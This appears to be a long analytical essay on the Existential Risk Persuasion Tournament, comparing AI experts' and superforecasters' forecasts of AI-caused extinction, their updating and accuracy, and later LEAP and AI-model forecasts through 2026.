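If the two groups had treated each other as peers, each should have moved to a common figure. The simplest choice is the average of the two probabilities, (6% + 0.5%) / 2 = 3.25%. Another option is to average the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the product of the odds. This gives odds of √(0.0638 × 0.00503) = 0.0179, or a probability of about 1.8%.

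| | First forecast | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3.25% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 3.25% | 1.8% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters should have multiplied their estimate by at least 3.5, but they lowered it by about a quarter. The experts ended at 3%, slightly past the average of the two groups' initial probabilities. In log odds, they moved 29% of the way to the superforecasters.

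Someone could object that individuals, rather than groups, deserve equal weight. Counting each of the 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts at their group's median lowers the averages to about 1.9% and 0.9%. The experts should then have lowered their forecasts further than they did, but the superforecasters should still have raised theirs.

The medians don't establish that the experts deferred and the superforecasters refused to. An expert might have lowered her forecast because she heard a good argument about the difficulty of killing people in remote places, which would have persuaded her even if it came from an anonymous stranger. If she was deferring, she would have moved on learning the superforecasters' number, even without hearing a reason for it. The departures and reassuring news described earlier could also have lowered the experts' median without any influence from the superforecasters.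 To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need a record of when each expert changed a forecast and what she had just read, or an experiment that showed some experts only the numbers and others only the arguments.

The superforecasters' failure to raise their estimates is also hard to interpret. The background material included earlier estimates, most of them about 5%. A superforecaster who read these and still answered 0.5% had already decided how much weight they deserved, so she learned almost nothing new when she met AI experts in the third stage and found that their estimates were about 6%. If she broke the equal weight rule, she did so in her first forecast, before anyone had tried to persuade her.

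After that, a Bayesian could reasonably move in either direction. Her 0.5% would include some allowance for good arguments she had not yet heard. If the specialists presented a weaker case than she expected, she should reduce that allowance and lower her estimate. She could not have expected her estimate to fall on average, though, since a Bayesian's possible later forecasts must average to her present one.

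### Searching for confirmation

The article's own explanation is that people notice, remember and accept evidence that fits what they already think. They do this more when no result will ever show they were wrong, as with forecasts for 2100.

Bias of this kind can push people further apart as well as stop them from converging. Suppose two readers see the same ten arguments, five of which should each multiply the odds of extinction by 1.5 and five of which should each divide them by 1.5. An unbiased reader would end with the odds she started with. But if each reader discounts the arguments she dislikes, so that each one changes her odds by a factor of only 1.2, the worried reader's odds rise by (1.5/1.2)⁵, or about threefold, and the sceptic's fall by the same factor. The ratio between their odds grows about ninefold, even though the arguments were balanced.

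In the XPT, the ratio between the two sides' odds narrowed slightly, and the worried side's median fell. This rules out, at least on average, a bias strong enough to outweigh everything else. It is still consistent with a milder bias, in which people already know the arguments for their own view and dismiss the rest.

The prizes for good comments offered little protection. As Karger explained to Rodriguez and Harris, teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, so they could reward what they already agreed with. *Tell Me Why* proposes a stricter arrangement in which each expert gives a belief and a rationale to a supervisor, who then states her own forecast. A logarithmic scoring rule pays each expert for how much the report improved the supervisor's forecasts, so a comment that only pleased her would earn nothing. But like the persuasion score in the 2022 plan,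 this scheme needs a known outcome, so it does not work for forecasts of extinction by 2100, where the article expects bias to be worst.

### Extreme about 2100, ordinary about 2024

Karger and colleagues cite two findings to support their explanation. One is that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range.

Part of the gap in forecasts for 2100 results from how FRI chose the groups. It compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, so their long-run forecasts were bound to differ. Their forecasts on shorter-run questions are more informative. Karger looked for shorter-run questions on which the two groups' medians were far apart, did not find much, and concluded that the groups were surprisingly similar.

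The article's mechanism predicts this pattern, since short-run answers get scored. Taking the proponents' beliefs at face value leads to the same prediction, because many of them expected change to come late and fast. Karger pointed out that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start. Suppose some measure of AI's effects stands at 100. One forecaster expects it to gain one point a year. Another expects it to gain one point in the first year, with the yearly gain doubling every decade. Their forecasts are 102 and 102.07 after two years, and 178 and about 3,190 after 78 years. Whether or not the second forecaster is right, her belief about growth is enough to explain why her forecasts are ordinary for 2024 and alarming for 2100, without assuming that she fears embarrassment.

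Short-run questions also tend to have data available. A forecaster can look up last year's figure and extend the trend, which pulls everyone towards the same answer whether or not the forecasts will be scored. The XPT's forecasts make it possible to roughly separate the effect of data from the effect of scoring.

| | Useful historical record | Little or no record |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome known by 2030 | Most short-run questions: little difference between the most and least worried | Extinction from AI by 2030: experts' median 200 times the superforecasters' |
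| Outcome unknown until 2100 | Extinction from natural causes: medians almost equal | Extinction from AI by 2100: experts' median eight times the superforecasters' |

Forecasters also won't be embarrassed in 2100 by their forecasts about asteroids, yet the two groups agreed about them. Agreement here is more closely associated with having a historical record than with the prospect of being scored. The upper right-hand cell is weaker evidence, because if humanity survives to 2030, neither a person who gave extinction a 0.02% chance nor one who gave it 0.0001% would be embarrassed. A defender of the article could add that few people have staked their reputations on asteroids, so the forecasters had no favoured view to confirm.

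Forecasts beyond 2100 are also hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of feedback freed people to exaggerate. The two sides of the follow-up debate nearly agreed about the next thousand years, at 40% and 30%, and the abstract of *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), on the Wharton School's page *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, reports that differences shrank as the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond. Forecasters won't get feedback on 2500 any sooner than on 2100, so if its absence led them to exaggerate, the gap should have stayed at least as wide. Cumulative probabilities cannot exceed 100%, and the concerned side's were already high by 2100, so the sceptics' had more room to rise. Even so, a sceptic determined to confirm that AI is harmless is very unlikely to have put the risk at about 30%.

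### Who predicted other people's forecasts well

The article also reports that strong proponents overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Someone who looks for confirmation will remember the teammates who agreed with her and may think they were the majority.

This finding overlaps with one FRI had announced two years earlier. *Intersubjective accuracy* is how closely someone's predictions of other participants' forecasts match those forecasts. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who scored higher on it gave lower estimates of extinction and catastrophe from every source. If the people with the highest estimates guess too high when predicting others' forecasts, they will have low intersubjective accuracy. For AI, the two results are therefore largely the same fact, not separate evidence.

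People tend to assume that others think as they do, which could produce that fact even if nobody was seeking confirmation of their own views. For example, every participant, worried or not, might predict a group's median by giving 70% weight to the true figure and 30% to her own forecast.

| Own forecast | Error in predicting superforecasters (0.38%) | Error in predicting AI experts (3%) |
|---|---|---|
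| 0.01% | 0.11 points | 0.90 points |
| 0.38% | None | 0.79 points |
| 3% | 0.79 points | None |
| 20% | 5.9 points | 5.1 points |

Everyone in this table has the same bias, but the person at 20% makes by far the largest errors about both groups. A probability can't be lower than zero, so a guess about the superforecasters can be at most 0.38 percentage points too low, but it can be many points too high. When most forecasts are small, a few worried people who project their views onto others will therefore look much worse at estimating what others believe than a few sceptics who do the same.

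The example doesn't match every result. If projection alone determined accuracy, AI experts with forecasts near 3% should have predicted other AI experts' forecasts better than superforecasters did, but in the tournament experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The superforecasters may have projected less, or thought harder about what specialists would say. Surveys of AI researchers had also published medians around 5% for years, which may have made the prediction easy.

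Intersubjective accuracy, or skill at predicting other people's forecasts, may not be a sign of who is right about extinction. People who predict others well seem somewhat more accurate on short-run questions, and if the same skill helped with 2100, the low forecasts would deserve more weight. But if people with low forecasts predicted others better only because they assumed others shared their views and the median happened to be low, the same pattern would appear whatever the true risk was. In a tournament where most people were very worried, that assumption would make the worried forecasters seem better at predicting others. FRI could check this by scoring predictions as ratios instead of percentage points, and by testing whether people with low estimates underestimated the AI experts' forecasts as reliably as people with high estimates overestimated the superforecasters'.

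### Whether sceptics had a matching fault

Both of the article's findings concern people who were very worried about AI. But the article sets out to explain the behaviour of both sides, and the superforecasters changed their forecasts less than the experts did. If people kept their views because they looked for confirmation, the sceptics must have done so too, and evidence about the worried group can't establish that.

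The superforecasters' reliance on *base rates*, the frequency with which similar things have happened before, is the most obvious possible source of bias. Starting from a base rate helps make superforecasters accurate, but it can also be an excuse for ignoring an argument. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years. If we assume one extinction in that many years and treat each year as equally dangerous, the chance of extinction in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is 78/300,000, or 0.026%. But no machine more capable than people has existed in human history, so the figure is not evidence of what one would do. A sceptic who prefers this base rate to other possible comparisons, such as what happened to large mammals after humans arrived, may be choosing the one that supports her view.

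The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction by AI has no *reference class*, a set of similar past cases from which to calculate a rate. This objection applies equally to low and high estimates, though sceptics often raise it against high ones. However, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% was about 15 times the base rate from human history, so the typical sceptic had not simply copied that rate.

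Researchers could ask worried and sceptical forecasters to rate matched rationales, some for high risk and some for low, and then revise their forecasts. Half the forecasters would answer about an AI outcome due within a year, knowing that FRI would publish their scores, and the other half about a similar outcome in 2100. If the article is right, forecasters should mark down unwelcome rationales more when the date is distant, and the sceptics should do so as much as the worried.

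## What the resolved questions and later forecasts show

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, so FRI could compare those forecasts with events. The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. None could show who was right about extinction, but they gave the first check on whether either group understood the pace of AI progress better.

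### Four results in AI

The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Three of the four outcomes were language models' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

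| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The ratios in the last column measure how strongly each result supports the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence. But all four could have happened because language models improved faster than either group expected. Even the experts gave the olympiad result less than a 10% chance. If the four count as a single result, the ratio is only about 3.

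An earlier series of contests supports the same conclusion. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt found that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH at first. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

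### Why the groups were equally accurate overall

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference.

The experts' lead in accuracy on AI could disappear in the overall results because experts in other fields expected too much change. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

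One group's few large errors can also be offset by the other group's many small ones. Suppose FRI had treated the four AI results as yes-or-no questions and used the Brier score, in which lower is better. The superforecasters' scores would have totaled 6.55 and the experts' 4.67. The experts would have lost that lead if, on each of the other 34 questions, they had given a 17% chance to something that did not happen and superforecasters had given it 1%.

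Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and both algorithms are hard to beat on such questions. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median did slightly better than assuming no change, though the evidence for this was weak, and it did not beat extending the trend.

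The participants did have some skill. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. But the algorithms' success does not help in estimating the risk of extinction. A rule that assumes no change puts the probability of human extinction at zero every year, and it will be right for as long as anyone is alive to check, whatever the true risk.

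FRI also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' forecasts of the risks by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the long-run risks. This fits the other results, because the accuracy score covers several subjects. Someone who forecast AI well and hydrogen badly would get a middling score, whatever she thought about AI and extinction.

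The lack of a significant correlation does not rule out a modest link. With 160 participants, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.16 to be statistically significant, and luck in the accuracy scores makes any real correlation look smaller. If a quarter of the variation in those scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about extinction would appear as about 0.15.

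This evidence is therefore some reason to give AI experts more weight than superforecasters on how fast AI will improve, but it is much less useful for judging whom to trust on extinction. The groups disagreed more about what would follow AGI than about when it would arrive, and the test scores are no evidence about whether a capable system would resist shutdown or whether governments would control it.

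### The forecast of training costs

The two groups moved much closer together on one AI question, which asked how much would be spent on computing power for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. One participant reported that the AI experts' median fell from $10 billion to $180 million over the tournament, apparently for the 2030 date. Superforecasters raised their forecasts slightly and ended with a median of about $100 million. The experts' median went from about a hundred times that figure to less than twice it, which closed almost nine-tenths of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

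According to the teams' summaries, the low forecasters argued that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years and that large companies were cutting spending. They expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset growth in model size, and a shortage of text to keep language models small. Some thought recent spending had been partly about status. Participants with higher forecasts pointed to competition between rich companies, the money AI might earn, and the possibility of a national megaproject.

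Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that forecasters who gave low numbers mostly multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Those who gave high numbers started from a company's budget or the cost of an earlier megaproject and assumed spending would quickly grow to match.

Superforecasters predicted that the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and experts of all kinds predicted $60 million. But Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, cited an estimate by Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that OpenAI had spent about $50 million training GPT-4 in August 2022. If so, the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low two months before the tournament closed. They could not have known GPT-4's cost, because OpenAI had not yet released the model, but they could have known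 that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. A reader of Hadshar's personal post *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* thought roughly half of that investment was for computing, and found the XPT forecasts baffling. Another replied that the forecasts were low but not ridiculous for the summer of 2022.

Developers rarely publish what their largest training runs cost, so a comparison with 2026 must rely on the trend. Epoch estimated from past data that spending on the largest runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year. Applying those rates to a starting figure of $50 million in August 2022 gives the following range.

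| | End of 2026 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's growth rates, applied to GPT-4's cost | $180 million to $830 million | $570 million to $11 billion |
| AI experts' first median | | $10 billion |
| AI experts' final median | | $180 million |
| Superforecasters' final median | | $100 million |

The experts' forecast for 2030 started near the top of the range and ended well below the bottom. For $180 million to be right, spending would have to grow only 17% a year from GPT-4's level, half the slowest rate in Epoch's range. In 2023, one participant had already seen an estimate that Anthropic's next model would cost as much as $150 million, more than the superforecasters expected anyone to spend by 2030. Simply extending the trend would have given both groups better forecasts than their discussion did.

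It is less certain that the superforecasters talked the experts into this mistake. Only five to seven AI experts answered the question, compared with 31 or 32 superforecasters, and half of all the experts left the tournament before the end. Suppose five experts forecast $60 million, $180 million, $10 billion, $12 billion and $20 billion. If the two highest leave and FRI removes their answers, the median falls from $10 billion to $180 million even though nobody changed a forecast. New respondents could also lower the median without anyone changing a forecast. Too few people gave both an early and a late answer for FRI to separate these effects from persuasion.

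Persuasion is still a plausible explanation for part of the fall. The groups moved towards each other, and the arguments for low spending were specific enough to convince someone who had entered a round number like $10 billion without much thought. If so, people changed their minds on a question where FRI paid for accuracy, and probably lost money by doing so. One superforecaster had forecast $12 billion for 2030 but did not bring the group's median anywhere near that figure.

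The mistake matters to forecasts of advanced AI's arrival. Hadshar put the XPT's figures for spending and algorithmic progress into Epoch's model of when transformative AI will arrive. FRI's survey defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The median date was 2036 with Epoch's own figures, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Spending growth made more difference than any other input. But the forecasters did not share the model's assumptions. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas superforecasters who answered the question directly gave 3.75%. Correcting their spending forecast might therefore have changed their view of AI risk very little.

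### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

In 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), which presented the first results, reported few differences between superforecasters and experts. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

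AI experts' and superforecasters' views on timing have since converged. In the XPT, the experts expected advanced AI in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI existed, meaning an affordable system that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

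The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the difference between them without any organised debate. New evidence about AI may have narrowed the gap where arguments had not, but most of these people had not taken part in the XPT, and the question did not ask about danger.

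In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about the risk of an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines this as AI directly killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave it a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The 2100 figure is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT, but more than twice the superforecasters' 2.13%.

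The lower figure fits the idea that the XPT attracted unusually worried experts, but it is weak evidence because LEAP also recruits economists and policy researchers, its members do not debate for months, and nearly four years of news separate the two surveys. When LEAP asked experts to assume that AI would match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 10%, still slightly below the XPT figure. When they assumed slow progress, their median was 2%.

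FRI's summary gives only the experts' medians for an AI catastrophe, so it does not show whether superforecasters are still several times less worried. It does compare the groups on a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance and experts 62%. Superforecasters evidently think AI could do harm, but they could still consider the death of hundreds of millions of people very unlikely. 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts.

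The two groups also agreed on part of the old argument about whether governments would step in, with both giving a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The models had already been released, so the order did not count as blocking a first release, but it gives some support to the XPT participants who expected governments to respond once they saw a danger.

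### Forecasts made by AI

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists the first four models as GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits a probability with a short rationale, and FRI reports the median. The models repeat this every week, according to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

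AIRO's first forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Each is higher than the LEAP experts' figure for the same date, and the 2100 figure is almost the same as the AI experts' figure in the XPT. The definitions are similar but not identical.

| | XPT | LEAP | AIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who forecasts | Superforecasters and experts, after four months of debate | A broader panel of experts and superforecasters, by survey | Four AI models |
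| Deaths required | At least 10% of humanity within five years | More than 10% of people alive at the start of a five-year period | At least 10% of the world's population |
| AI's role | The cause of the deaths | The direct cause | The proximate cause |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% | Experts 5% | 12.3% |

The headline forecasts from LEAP and AIRO concern catastrophe, so neither gives a new figure to compare with the XPT's 3% and 0.38% for extinction. AIRO does include a question about AI taking power away from humanity, an outcome the XPT left out.

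AIRO's 12.3% is not independent support for the XPT experts' 12%, because the models can find the XPT's results online and were probably trained on discussions of them. The models' forecasts also differ. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

FRI argues for listening to the models because one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting accuracy. Like the XPT's 38 questions, ForecastBench measures skill only on events that resolve soon. AI progress may also be especially hard to forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote that the best human and AI forecasters had underestimated it every year. His example was their summer 2026 forecast, which gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, before the end of the year.

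AIRO's models also forecast how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. Each model assumed a level of AI ability that it gave only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded within six months. Under that assumption, its forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was typically 1.42 times as high. Alexander reported that when FRI tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions.

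### Whether anyone asked the original participants again

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed XPT participants between November 2022 and February 2023, immediately after the tournament. As Hadshar noted, OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period. No later survey of the same people seems to have appeared. FRI said that participants were no longer updating their forecasts and that it planned to hold the tournament again.

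We therefore do not know whether superforecasters who gave the olympiad result a 2% chance became more worried about extinction when it happened. Asking them would help explain the original disagreement more than another round of debate would. If they raised their extinction forecasts, missing evidence would explain part of the disagreement. If they accepted that AI was improving faster than they had expected but did not change those forecasts, the disagreement would be mainly about what capable AI would do.

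The cruxes from the 2023 debate have not settled the question either. They concern events by 2030, and FRI does not appear to have announced that any have resolved.

### When a decision depends on the choice of group

Clancy used the XPT to study whether faster scientific progress is good for humanity. In his model, science makes people richer and healthier but also helps terrorists engineer viruses. He left out the dangers of AI, partly because AI companies work largely outside the universities and public agencies whose research he was considering.

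He converted the groups' forecasts into yearly risks from advanced biotechnology. The experts' figure was 20 times the superforecasters' for deaths and 140 times for extinction. The difference on deaths did not affect his conclusion. Leaving extinction aside, science remains worthwhile in his model unless the new dangers kill an extra 0.15% of people a year, and he argued that both groups' forecasts were well below that.

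Extinction changes the answer because it also destroys whatever value the future would have had. In a simplified version of the calculation, faster science is worthwhile if

B > p × V

where B is its benefit, p is the added probability of extinction, and V is the value of humanity's future. The decision switches when V equals B/p. In one version of Clancy's model, the experts' forecasts make faster science harmful if the future is worth more than 100 years of humanity's present welfare. If nothing else in the calculation changed, a risk 140 times smaller would raise that threshold to 14,000 years. Someone who values the future at 1,000 years of present welfare should slow science down if she trusts the experts and speed it up if she trusts the superforecasters.

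Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters. The accuracy results FRI published the following year do not support siding with either group, since the groups did equally well and accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about long-run risks. The extinction figures are also based on the survey FRI ran after the tournament, so the participants had not debated them.

A government that banned any AI development with more than a 1% risk of extinction would also have to choose between the groups, because their estimates fall on either side of that limit. If the limit were 0.1% or 5%, both estimates would lead to the same decision, so the government would not need to work out which group is right.

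### Questions due in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. The median for experts in all fields was 3%.

A yes from Bostrom would be stronger evidence than a no. If he affirms that AGI exists, the result will favour the AI experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 99 to 91, because both groups expected a no. Even if AGI arrives early, that won't settle what it would do to humanity, on which the groups disagreed more.

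Other questions cover the date of the first advanced AI, US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. The answers could show whether AI is changing the economy as well as passing tests. A question on the cost of the largest AI experiment will also be resolved, and a panel of experts will decide the answer if no authoritative figure exists.

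Outside AI, FRI will score forecasts of global temperature, solar and wind power, green hydrogen and carbon capture. It will also check whether nuclear weapons have caused significant casualties and how many international health emergencies have killed at least 10,000 people. Both groups expected about two such emergencies.

FRI can use these answers to test whether people who forecast well two or three years ahead also forecast well eight years ahead, and whether good eight-year forecasters differ from the others in their views about extinction. The eight-year forecasts are the longest-range ones FRI can score before the 2050 questions resolve.
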